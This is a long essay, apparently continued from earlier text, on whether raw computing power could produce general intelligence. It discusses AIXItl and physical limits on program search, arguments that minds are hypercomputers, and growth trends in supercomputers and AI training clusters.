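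Hutter proves that AIXItl, measured by the reward it can justify, does at least as well as any program that is within set limits on size and speed and has a short enough proof. If such a program exists for human-level intelligence, someone running AIXItl would need to know only upper limits on the program's size, speed and proof length. This is the best formal support found so far for the claim that computing power is sufficient for intelligence, but it assumes that an ordinary computer can do what a mind does.

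However, the proof requirement rules out many programs. Hutter admits that some programs may act well without being able to justify their actions in reasonable time. Large neural networks seem to be like this, since nobody knows how to prove useful limits on how much reward one would earn in the real world. AIXItl might exclude the kind of program that has worked best in practice.

AIXItl is a short program, because it contains little more than instructions for a search and the limits on size, time and proof length. So a short program can be extremely capable if it has enough time. A program search that doesn't favor fast programs might return something like AIXItl, which would be too slow to use on a real computer.

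### How far physics allows the search to go

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run under the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter contains mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, of energy. If all of it went into computing, a one-kilogram machine would perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Real laptops are far slower, mainly because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach the limit.

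Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same rule to everything within about ten billion light years. That matter could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. Lloyd also estimates, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations.

These limits are tiny compared with the number of possible programs. Each extra byte (8 bits) multiplies that number by 256, and there are 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, programs of 50 bytes, the length of about one short line of text. The table shows the greatest length at which each machine could try every program once, on the very generous assumption that trying a program takes a single operation.

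| Machine | Operations | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, for one year | 5 × 10^25 | 10 bytes |
| All computers up to 2001 | 2 × 10^31 | 13 bytes |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, for one year | 2 × 10^58 | 24 bytes |
| The universe so far | 10^120 | 49 bytes |

Lloyd counts very small logical operations, while El Capitan's figure is in FLOP, each of which takes many of those operations. Even if each FLOP took 60,000 of them, that would add only two bytes. His estimate for the universe is accurate only to within a factor of about ten, which matters even less.

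Even exponential growth in hardware would not make the search practical. If computing power grew tenfold every year, the search could cover programs one byte longer about every two and a half years. Lloyd's small computer could try every 24-byte program in about 134 days, but it would need 94 years to try every 25-byte program.

If AIXItl had to consider programs as long as the human genome (750 million bytes), the factor 2^l would have 1.8 billion digits. Evolution needed only about 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate, because it worked in stages, as Moravec pointed out, and didn't try genomes blindly. The table therefore shows that a search for intelligence needs guidance that rules out nearly all the candidates without trying them, not that such a search is hopeless.

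### What small approximations have done

For nearly a decade nobody knew whether AIXI could lead to a working program. Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation by scaling down both of its impossible parts. Their agent replaced the set of all programs with a weighted mixture of simple prediction rules, which looked back over at most the last 96 bits of its experience. It sampled a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures rather than considering all of them, and spent more effort on the promising ones.

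They ran the program on a workstation with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. On eight small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker, it did as well as or better than two rival learning programs. It started without the rules of any of these games but, with enough practice and search, came close to the best possible play.

The agent needed a lot of practice for such easy problems. It took half a million steps of experience at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, and five million at the poker game. In another problem, a tiger hides behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening either. The agent simulated 25,000 futures for each decision, which took over ten seconds. The team also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings.

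These results were good for 2009 and showed that the theory could inspire a working program. But such an agent cannot detect patterns that depend on anything more than 96 bits back, so the team had given up most of the generality that makes AIXI interesting.

### The choice of reference machine

AIXI is defined using a reference machine U, and the length of a program depends on which machine runs it. This hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translator program of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Hutter's early papers describe AIXI as free of adjustable parameters and treat its dependence on U as slight.

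Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of universal Turing machine can greatly affect how AIXI behaves. They constructed a machine that assigns a high probability, such as 99%, to a world that looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of worlds while the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it receives no reward ever again. With that machine, departing from the policy is worth at most 1% of the maximum reward, so AIXI does nothing as long as its expected reward for doing nothing is higher than that.

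The agent never discovers that the punishment isn't real, because it would have to risk the punishment to find out. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a sequence predictor sees the right answer at every step, whatever it guessed. More computing power doesn't help, because AIXI already has all it could use and lacks only the experience.

Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments. AIXI scores highest on this scale by definition. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a scale built on another. They concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory" and that their results undermine all the existing proofs of its optimality.

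These machines are admittedly contrived. No one would choose one that threatens hell for disobedience, and Leike and Hutter say that adding some deliberate exploration to AIXI reduces the problem. But nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines with a short translator to or from some standard machine, but that leaves open how to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic machine as an example of how AIXI can fail to reach optimal behaviour.

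### Is the ideal useful?

Hutter defends AIXI by arguing that he has "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions", and that a formal theory is often a great step forward even if nobody can compute its answers. No real computer can search every chess game to the end, but chess programs grew out of attempts to cut that search short, and Veness and colleagues hope that AIXI can guide research in a similar way. Others use AIXI to study what powerful agents might do. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call it a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI, and define a new agent that comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run without predicting its whole environment.

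Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine either. The comparison is too generous, because thermodynamics lets an engineer calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures and see how far a real engine falls short. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, so the theory can't be used to measure how far a real system is from the limit.

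Critics reply that we can learn nothing about machines that anyone could build by studying an agent with unlimited computing power, and Hutter himself gives a good example. RSA, a common method of encryption, is secure because factoring very large numbers takes too long. AIXI could read an RSA message easily, because the procedure for breaking the code is short to describe and the time it takes to run doesn't matter. A real machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still be unable to read the message. Since AIXI has no limit on its computation, it can't show how a machine should decide what is worth thinking about, which is most of the problem for any real machine. Hutter concedes that he seems "to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level".

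Some researchers now think that language models have narrowed the gap. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims to prove that training such a model approximates Solomonoff's prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes how a model trained on many different tasks can come to predict like a weighted mixture of hypotheses. If these accounts are right, larger models trained on more varied data would come closer to the ideal, which would give their builders a theoretical reason to continue. But an approximation can improve with scale and still be very poor, and neither account shows that these models will reach human level at an affordable size. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

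The critics are right about forecasting. AIXItl shows that enough computing power can replace insight, but it needs more than any hardware trend will ever supply. Moravec's conversion premise is about what happens at 10^14 operations per second, and a theorem about a machine larger than the universe gives no reason to expect success at that speed. The defenders have a better case when it comes to defining the problem. Hutter's work separates the parts of intelligence that faster hardware could in principle provide from those it could not, such as a goal and the experience an agent must gather for itself.

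## Does general intelligence need a machine beyond any ordinary computer?

The argument from computing power relies on estimates of the power needed to run a brain or repeat evolution, all of which assume that an ordinary computer can do what a mind does. If general intelligence needs a hypercomputer, that assumption is false, and no supercomputer would be enough, even with unlimited computing power. AIXItl, for example, would fail because it searches only ordinary programs, none of which would be a mind.

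Evidence that minds are hypercomputers is hard to find, because a person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime. An ordinary computer could in principle store any finite set of answers in a table and look them up. The table would be impractically large, and somebody would have to know the answers beforehand, but no list of human achievements is beyond a Turing machine. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to argue from how the brain works, or from what people could do in principle with unlimited time.

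### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves open

The Church-Turing thesis doesn't settle the matter. As Copeland points out in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the thesis is about what human clerks can compute, and a machine might have basic operations that no clerk could perform. His example is an imaginary device that stores numbers as exact amounts of electric charge. To compare two numbers, it combines a charge for the first with an opposite charge for the second, then prints 1 if nothing is left over and 0 otherwise.

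No Turing machine can determine whether two numbers are equal for every pair whose digits it can calculate. If the numbers first differ at the millionth digit, the machine will eventually reach the difference, but if they are equal it may compare digits for ever. Copeland describes a device that could do this for every pair, as an illustration and not as something to build.

People usually hold that the brain is an ordinary computer, that an ordinary computer could simulate it (as one can simulate a hurricane), or that no computer could. Copeland adds that the brain might be a hypercomputer, or that only a hypercomputer could simulate it. A large enough supercomputer could reproduce a mind's behaviour only if one of the first two views is right.

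Müller (2011) disputes Copeland's historical account of Turing's thesis in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*. Turing's 1936 paper describes a computable number as one that a machine can write down, and in 1947 he treated "rule of thumb" processes and machine processes as the same thing. But even if Turing meant his thesis to cover every machine, his analysis of clerks could not establish a claim about physics. Copeland is right that the thesis doesn't exclude hypercomputers, but this is no reason to think that one exists, still less that the human brain is one.

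### Where a hypercomputer gets its extra power

The philosopher Toby Ord describes ten hypercomputer designs in his survey *Hypercomputation* (2002). The oldest is the oracle machine, which Turing introduced in 1939. It is a Turing machine with an "oracle", a black box that can determine whether any whole number belongs to a particular set. To check the number 17, the machine places two markers 17 squares apart on its tape, and the oracle switches the machine into one state if 17 is in the set and another if it isn't.

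If the set encodes the answers to the halting problem, the machine can solve that problem for every ordinary program. It still can't solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle, which would take a stronger oracle, and so on without end. All the extra power comes from the oracle, and Turing did not explain how one might work. Cooper (2009), in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, quotes Martin Davis's view that Turing wanted only to solve a technical problem in logic and wasn't thinking of building anything.

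Trial-and-error machines, which Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam proposed separately in 1965, get their power from a looser definition of an answer. The machine may change its answer a finite number of times, and only the last one counts. To decide whether a program halts, it first answers "no", then runs the program and switches to "yes" if the program stops. The last answer is always right, but if it is "no", the user may never know that it is final. A laptop can follow this procedure, so if minds exceed Turing machines only in this sense, a supercomputer can exceed them in the same way.

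The accelerating Turing machine, which does each step in half the time of the previous step, gets its power from finishing infinitely many steps. Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis extended the idea to a machine that completes an infinite series of steps, returns to the start of its tape and begins another series.

Müller doubts that even the simple version can deliver an answer. He compares it to a lamp that somebody switches on and off infinitely many times in a minute. There is no last switching, so the description doesn't determine whether the lamp is on afterwards. He argues that the machine's description likewise doesn't determine what its answer square holds after two minutes. One could add a rule that the machine's activity fixes the final state, but then a machine that tracked whether its latest step was odd or even would have to end up showing whether infinity is odd or even.

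This objection is stronger against the lamp than against the halting machine, which changes its answer square at most once. The rule that a square keeps its value unless the machine changes it is enough to determine the halting machine's answer, but it doesn't apply to a square that, like the lamp, never stops changing.

The physical problem is much worse. If the first step takes a minute and each later step takes half as long as the one before, by the 176th step the machine would have to run faster than Lloyd's limit on the speed of a one-kilogram computer. Doubling the computer's mass would allow only one more step.

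A machine can also produce uncomputable output without gaining any useful power. If it prints the results of fair coin tosses forever, its output is almost certainly uncomputable, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. But nobody can use the results to solve the halting problem. Ord therefore asks whether people could harness an uncomputable process, which requires them to know what function it computes and to keep its errors small. A brain that contained an uncomputable process would also need to harness it.

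### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

The model closest to a brain is the one that Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, developed. It has a fixed number of artificial neurons, and each neuron repeatedly updates a number between 0 and 1. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, give the rule:

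x_i(t+1) = σ(Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i).

Here x_i(t) is the state of neuron i at step t, and u_j(t) is an outside input. The weights a_ij and b_ij set the strengths of the connections, c_i is a constant, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The network's computing power depends on what kind of numbers its weights are. With whole-number weights, it has only a fixed amount of memory. With rational weights (fractions such as 3/8), it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, because a neuron can store a whole tape in the digits of its state. With arbitrary real weights, it can solve any yes-or-no problem given exponential time, which can multiply with each extra symbol of input. If the time can grow only as a fixed power of the input's length, the network can't solve every such problem, but it can still solve some that no Turing machine can.

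In a simplified example, all programs are numbered, and one weight is a binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it runs for ever. If the weight starts 0.1011, then programs 1, 3 and 4 halt and program 2 doesn't. Doubling the fraction moves its first digit in front of the point, where the network can read it. The network then removes that digit and doubles again, repeating this until it reaches the digit for the program being checked.

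As Davis objected, the weight in this example already contains the answers, so the network does not work out whether a program halts. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, Davis (2002) argues that a weight is in effect an input, so Siegelmann gets arbitrary outputs "by allowing arbitrary inputs", which he did not find astounding. He was answering José Félix Costa, who had pointed out that the network's official inputs are finite and had said he was not claiming anyone could build it. Davis also observed, as Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz report, that infinitely many digits are not enough by themselves. A weight such as π adds nothing, because a Turing machine can calculate its digits.

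Siegelmann's laboratory replies, on its UMass page *Super-Turing Computation*, that nobody has to write the real number down, because any process that a real number affects may go beyond Turing machines. In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, Siegelmann (1995) describes a simple chaotic system with the same computational power as her networks and conjectures that it models natural phenomena. If it does, nature could supply the real-number weights that her networks need.

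Nearly all real numbers are uncomputable, so if a synapse's strength were infinitely precise, it would almost certainly be uncomputable too. But its digits would probably be as useless as coin tosses. For a brain to solve the halting problem with such a synapse, evolution or growth would have to put the answers into those digits without any means of working them out.

Noise adds to the difficulty. The philosopher David Chalmers, in an argument that Copeland quotes, says that random fluctuations obscure all detail beyond some level, perhaps one part in 10^10, so a Turing machine that tracks the system slightly more precisely than that would perform as well as the system itself. One part in 10^10 is about 33 binary digits, so the weight in the example could hold reliable answers for only 33 programs.

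Copeland replies that Siegelmann and Sontag also have a version with limited precision that still exceeds Turing machines. But the precision this version needs grows with the length of the calculation, with no overall limit.

He also questions whether noise has a fixed minimum level. Perhaps an ordinary program could simulate the brain at each level of noise, but no general method could produce the program for the next lower level. That is logically possible, but a brain works for a limited time and over a limited range of noise levels, so a single program could combine the finitely many programs needed to simulate it.

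Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, for a wide class of analogue machines and types of noise, even a tiny amount of noise reduces the machine to the power of a computer with fixed memory, which is less powerful than a Turing machine. Real computers also have fixed memory, so this limit doesn't prevent anyone from building a mind, but it does mean that Siegelmann's theorem has little bearing on brains.

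### Building one and checking its answers

Proposals for a physical hypercomputer usually need something infinite, and Müller's list includes infinite memory, infinitely fast movement and infinitely precise measurement. The best-known proposal, by Gábor Etesi and István Németi, uses a large rotating black hole. A computer stays outside and runs a program that may never stop, while its owner falls in. General relativity allows paths on which a finite time passes for the owner and an infinite time for the computer. If the program stops, the computer sends a signal. If the owner reaches a certain point without receiving one, the owner can conclude that the program never stops.

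The computer would need to last for ever, with unlimited energy and memory, and its owner could not come back to report the answer. Cooper finds the proposal closely argued and thinks it stands up fairly well to Davis's criticism, but he also quotes Davis asking whether anyone could build a device to exploit the effect. The proposal is irrelevant to human intelligence because human brains don't operate near black holes.

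A hypercomputer's answers would also be hard to check. *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* describes an imaginary unveiling of a machine whose engineers guarantee that it prints an uncomputable sequence of numbers. The audience sees only finitely many numbers however long it watches, and any finite list is also the beginning of a computable sequence. The builders of OpticARNN, an optical prototype of Siegelmann's network, face this problem when they claim that their experiments show it computing more than a Turing machine can.

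Output alone can't prove that a machine is a hypercomputer, but there could still be evidence that it is one. Suppose a machine correctly answered a thousand halting questions that nobody had been able to answer, and mathematicians later confirmed each answer. If a well-tested physical theory also explained why the machine should work, it would be reasonable to trust its next answer. Scientists accept the laws of physics on finite evidence too. But humans have no such record with halting questions, and no tested theory predicts that they should.

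Even the harshest critics of hypercomputers do not call them impossible. According to Sicard-Ramírez's *CM0081 Formal Languages and Automata Hypercomputation* (2024), Davis asked in 1958 how anyone could rule out an extraterrestrial visitor one day giving us such a device, though he thought there were "fairly convincing reasons" to believe this would never happen. In 2004 Davis still accepted that some unknown physical process might be usable in this way, as quoted in Ord's *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004). *Practical Intractability* (2012), a critique of the field, also treats the question as one about what physics allows anyone to build.

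### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The most famous argument that minds exceed computers doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. The philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. It starts from Kurt Gödel's proof of 1931 that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. The argument goes like this:

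1. If a mathematician's mind worked like a Turing machine, some formal system F would prove exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its "Gödel sentence", a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".
3. The mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the first premise.

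The third premise is the weak one. The Gödel sentence is true only if F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. F can prove "if F is consistent, then the Gödel sentence is true", so the mathematician knows more than F only if he also knows that F is consistent, and F is supposed to capture his own reasoning.

People can't be sure of their own consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms he thought were plainly true, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. A formal description of everything a mathematician could prove would also be enormously complicated, and he might not know whether it was consistent, or even that it described him.

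Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern what they accept after careful reflection. He also gave a second version of the argument in 1994. Suppose a mathematician learns that he is the formal system F. He trusts his own reasoning, so he concludes that F proves only truths. He can then prove F's Gödel sentence, which F can't do, so he isn't F.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that Penrose's argument depends on assuming that we can know our own reasoning to be sound. He showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if we are not machines, so we have to give it up, and Penrose's argument fails without it. Turing had made a simpler point in 1947, that Gödel's theorem doesn't limit the intelligence of a machine that may make mistakes, as people do.

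Penrose thinks the uncomputable part of thought comes from the collapse of quantum states, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would last about 10^-13 seconds, far too short to affect a neuron. Hameroff and his colleagues have argued that they last much longer. But long-lived quantum states would not be enough to make thought uncomputable, because standard quantum computers compute only what Turing machines can. Penrose's theory also requires a new law of physics with uncomputable effects that the brain can use.

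In 2025 Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two other physicists made a similar argument. They used Gödel's theorem to argue that a complete theory of physics must go beyond computation, so no computer could simulate the universe. But a computer can simulate a system without being able to prove every truth about it. For example, any laptop can run the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, even though no program can answer every question about what a pattern in the game will eventually do.

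### Reasoning about the uncomputable

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, has given several other arguments that people hypercompute. The one in Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, can be set out in three steps:

1. People think about functions that no Turing machine can compute, or they could not have developed the mathematics of hypercomputation.
2. To do this they use formal schemes that the languages of Turing machines cannot directly represent.
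3. This is evidence that their minds are more than Turing machines.

Bringsjord adds what he calls empirical evidence. In 1637 Descartes predicted that machines would never use language as people do, and would always lack the general reason that lets people deal with every situation. In 2009 Bringsjord wrote that this prophecy "still stands". Language models have since badly weakened the part about language. A machine's failure to match people so far would also be equally good evidence that its programs were poor or its hardware slow, as Moravec thought.

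The first step is true, but the third doesn't follow from it, because one can reason about a function without computing it. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is a few lines long. Mathematicians can follow it, and ordinary computers have checked formal versions of it, without having to solve the halting problem.

Bringsjord anticipates a related reply to the second step, which is that AI researchers will translate the schemes into ordinary formal languages without losing any meaning. He suggests that AGI researchers might look for new formalisms instead, but he does not show that the translation must fail. Mathematicians write about infinitely long formulas using finitely many symbols, and a computer can manipulate those symbols too.

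His earlier "modal argument", written with Konstantine Arkoudas in 2004, is an attempt to derive a fact about human minds from a possibility. They argue that it is at least mathematically possible that human minds are hypercomputers. But an ordinary machine is one by nature and could not have been a hypercomputer, so they conclude that human minds are not ordinary machines.

The argument relies too much on the word "possible". If the word means only that nobody has found a contradiction in the idea, it doesn't follow that a human mind really could have been a hypercomputer. The argument also works in reverse: it seems just as possible that minds are ordinary machines, and if a hypercomputer is one by nature, it follows that minds are not hypercomputers. Bringsjord and Arkoudas thought that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose had failed.

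### The busy-beaver argument

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues tried a more concrete problem, which involves Turing machines that have n internal states, use two symbols and start on a blank tape. Some of these machines run forever and others stop. In one common version, the busy-beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before stopping. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

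No program can calculate BB(n) for every n. Anyone who knew BB(n) could settle the halting problem for all these machines by running each one for BB(n) steps, because any machine still running after that would never stop. In outline, the argument is that people have found the first few values and can eventually find the next one each time, so they could eventually find them all, which no Turing machine can do.

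In 2024, an international online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the next value, BB(5), is 47,176,870. The machine that runs for that many steps had been known since about 1990, but it was hard to show that no other machine runs for longer before stopping. The group sorted through about 181 million machines. Programs that recognise common ways of running for ever dealt with most of them, and people had to handle a few separately. Coq, a program that checks proofs, then verified the whole argument.

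This is a poor example of people doing what computers can't. Computers did most of the work, and an ordinary program checked the rest. Each individual value is also computable, since a program can simply print it, and a very short one can print 47,176,870. Only a method that works for every n would exceed a Turing machine, but the collaboration had to invent new methods for particular machines.

The evidence also suggests that people will get stuck. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, stops only if a simple sequence of numbers eventually behaves in a very unlikely way, and nobody knows how to prove that the machine never stops. In 2025 a member of the community showed that BB(6) is larger than a tower of exponents made of ten million tens.

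Researchers have also built a machine with fewer than 750 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics are inconsistent. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that the machine runs for ever, so nobody can use them to establish the corresponding busy-beaver number. People could add stronger axioms, but they would need to keep choosing correct ones for ever, which the argument simply assumes they can do.

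### Wiedermann's evolving systems

Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion about machines. Wiedermann (2010), in *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would interact with its surroundings and change over time, without any single fixed program that determined its whole history.
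2. In the mathematical theory of such "non-uniform" systems, some of them can do what no Turing machine can.
3. So AGI systems have more than a Turing machine's power.

He also proves that these systems form an endless hierarchy, each able to solve problems that the ones below it cannot. He thinks this helps explain why human mathematicians seemed to Penrose to go beyond computation.

The second premise is correct, but the extra power comes from outside the system. A Turing machine normally gets a finite input and works alone. If a system keeps receiving information or modifications for ever, and these follow no computable pattern, its behaviour need not follow one either. Davis's objection to Siegelmann applies here too, with the world rather than the weights as the source of what is uncomputable. As Cooper explains, a defender of the standard theory can treat the machine and whatever it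 interacts with as one larger machine, which exceeds a Turing machine only if the surroundings already do.

Cooper gives an example that other researchers have used to argue that interaction goes beyond algorithms. A cook following a recipe has to toss a mixture lightly until it is crumbly. No computer can predict how long that will take, because it depends on things like the humidity of the kitchen. But a robot with a camera and an ordinary program can look at the bowl and stop when the mixture is ready.

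Wiedermann's result therefore doesn't count against supercomputers. A supercomputer with sensors, an internet connection and regular software changes would belong to the class of systems he describes. If the world contains a usable source of uncomputable information, an ordinary computer connected to that source could use it too.

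## How fast has supercomputing power grown, and what limits it?

Even if an ordinary computer can do what a mind does, a forecast of AGI also needs Moravec's second premise, that hardware will reach size X by date T. Scientific supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, 10^16 in 2011 and 10^18 in 2022, so by many estimates of the brain's computing power they have been fast enough for years. Their growth has since slowed sharply, but the computing power of the clusters that companies build for AI has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, as the companies buy more chips and faster ones.

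### The fastest machines since 1993

TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Each machine on the list solves a huge set of linear equations, a test called High Performance Linpack, using 64-bit numbers accurate to about 16 decimal digits. The table shows some of the machines that ranked first. The last column is the average yearly growth since the row above.

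| List | Machine | FLOP/s | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 6.0 × 10^10 | |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.1× |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | 3.6 × 10^13 | 2.0× |
| June 2005 | BlueGene/L | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.6× |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.0× |
| November 2011 | K | 1.1 × 10^16 | 2.0× |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.5× |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.7× |
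| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1.2× |

The record speed roughly doubled every year until 2011, the same rate Moravec had reported for the late 1990s. It took a little over six years to rise from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, the speed of the K computer in TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). The next hundredfold increase took more than ten years, ending with Frontier in TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). At the pace since then, a tenfold increase would take about fifteen years.

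In November 2005, after an upgrade to 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, BlueGene/L was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, according to eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List*. That comparison holds only if the brain's speed is close to Moravec's estimate of 10^14. If he was right, the hardware for a mind existed in 2005, but it belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and AI researchers had nothing like it. Hanson had asked about this gap between the largest machine anybody owns and the one a typical researcher can use.

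Part of the slowdown comes from the physics of chips. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the loss of momentum across the list to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage, so they could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without making the chip hotter. By the mid-2000s, the voltage could hardly fall any further. Builders could still add processors, but each one increased the machine's power use.

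BlueGene/L used 716 kilowatts, according to TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), and LineShine uses about 42 megawatts. LineShine is 16,000 times as fast because it uses 59 times as much power and is about 270 times as efficient. Recent efficiency gains have been small. LineShine, a Chinese machine without the specialised accelerators that most of its rivals use, gets 52 billion FLOP/s per watt, the same as Frontier four years earlier. The most efficient machine on the list gets 73 billion.

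The latest list also has only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). TOP500 (2020) had already reported flattening growth and a record low in new entries before the AI boom, so AI can't be the whole explanation for the slowdown, but it's now a large part of it. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI companies have bought so much memory and so many other components that supercomputer builders struggle to get them.

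### Why AI clusters need a separate ranking

AI clusters rarely appear on the TOP500 list, and their advertised speeds aren't comparable with those on it, because most AI work uses much less precise numbers than the TOP500 benchmark does. A weather simulation can go wrong if small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Rounding errors matter less when training a neural network, because each adjustment is already a noisy estimate from a sample of the data. Engineers therefore use 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to about three decimal digits, or even 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. Circuits for short numbers are smaller and use less power, so a chip can hold far more of them.

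The same machine's speed can vary by more than a factor of a hundred depending on the precision used. Lux, a new American system that ranked 14th on the November 2026 TOP500 list, can do 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 64 bits, 2 × 10^19 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^19 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). A speed reported without its precision could therefore place Lux below Fugaku or above every machine on the list.

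The ranking changes again in a test that depends heavily on fetching data from memory. El Capitan reaches less than 1% of its Linpack speed in this test, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Fugaku, which ranks ninth on Linpack, comes third and is 8% slower than El Capitan.

Usable computing power also depends on the links between chips. A Linpack score measures a whole machine working on one problem, while estimates for AI sites usually add up the maximum speeds of the chips, whether or not those chips could usefully train a single model together.

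Lower precisions are probably fairer for comparisons with the brain, because nothing suggests that a synapse's strength is meaningful to 16 digits. The standard unit for AI clusters is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Carlsmith estimates that the same speed is probably enough to match a brain.

### The growth of AI clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the computing performance of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, measured at 16-bit precision. Their cost rose 1.9-fold a year, and their power use doubled each year. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with about 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

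The trends have held so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts would have given about 850 by then. Colossus 2 was still the largest in November, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reported that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

In November, the 96 sites that Epoch tracks had the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro, including 2.1 million at the two largest. Together, the sites could perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is enough for 16 million brains by Carlsmith's figure. Even if the correct figure is a thousand times higher, the sites have enough computing power for 16,000 brains, so a shortage of raw speed can't explain why nobody has built a working mind.

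### Training runs

The total computation used to train a model has grown faster than the clusters' computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest training run it could estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. At full speed, the chips could have done about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in those hours, so the compute and chip-hour estimates are consistent if the chips averaged a little over half their full speed.

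The figures are much less certain for closed models, whose developers publish few details. Epoch AI inferred the training compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and the plausible range spans a factor of nine. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

No reliable public estimates exist of the training compute used for the leading closed models of 2026. A year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run on Epoch's public record. Nobody outside the companies can say whether growth continued at fivefold a year, but if it did, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, several times more than the slower rate in Crox's comparison implies.

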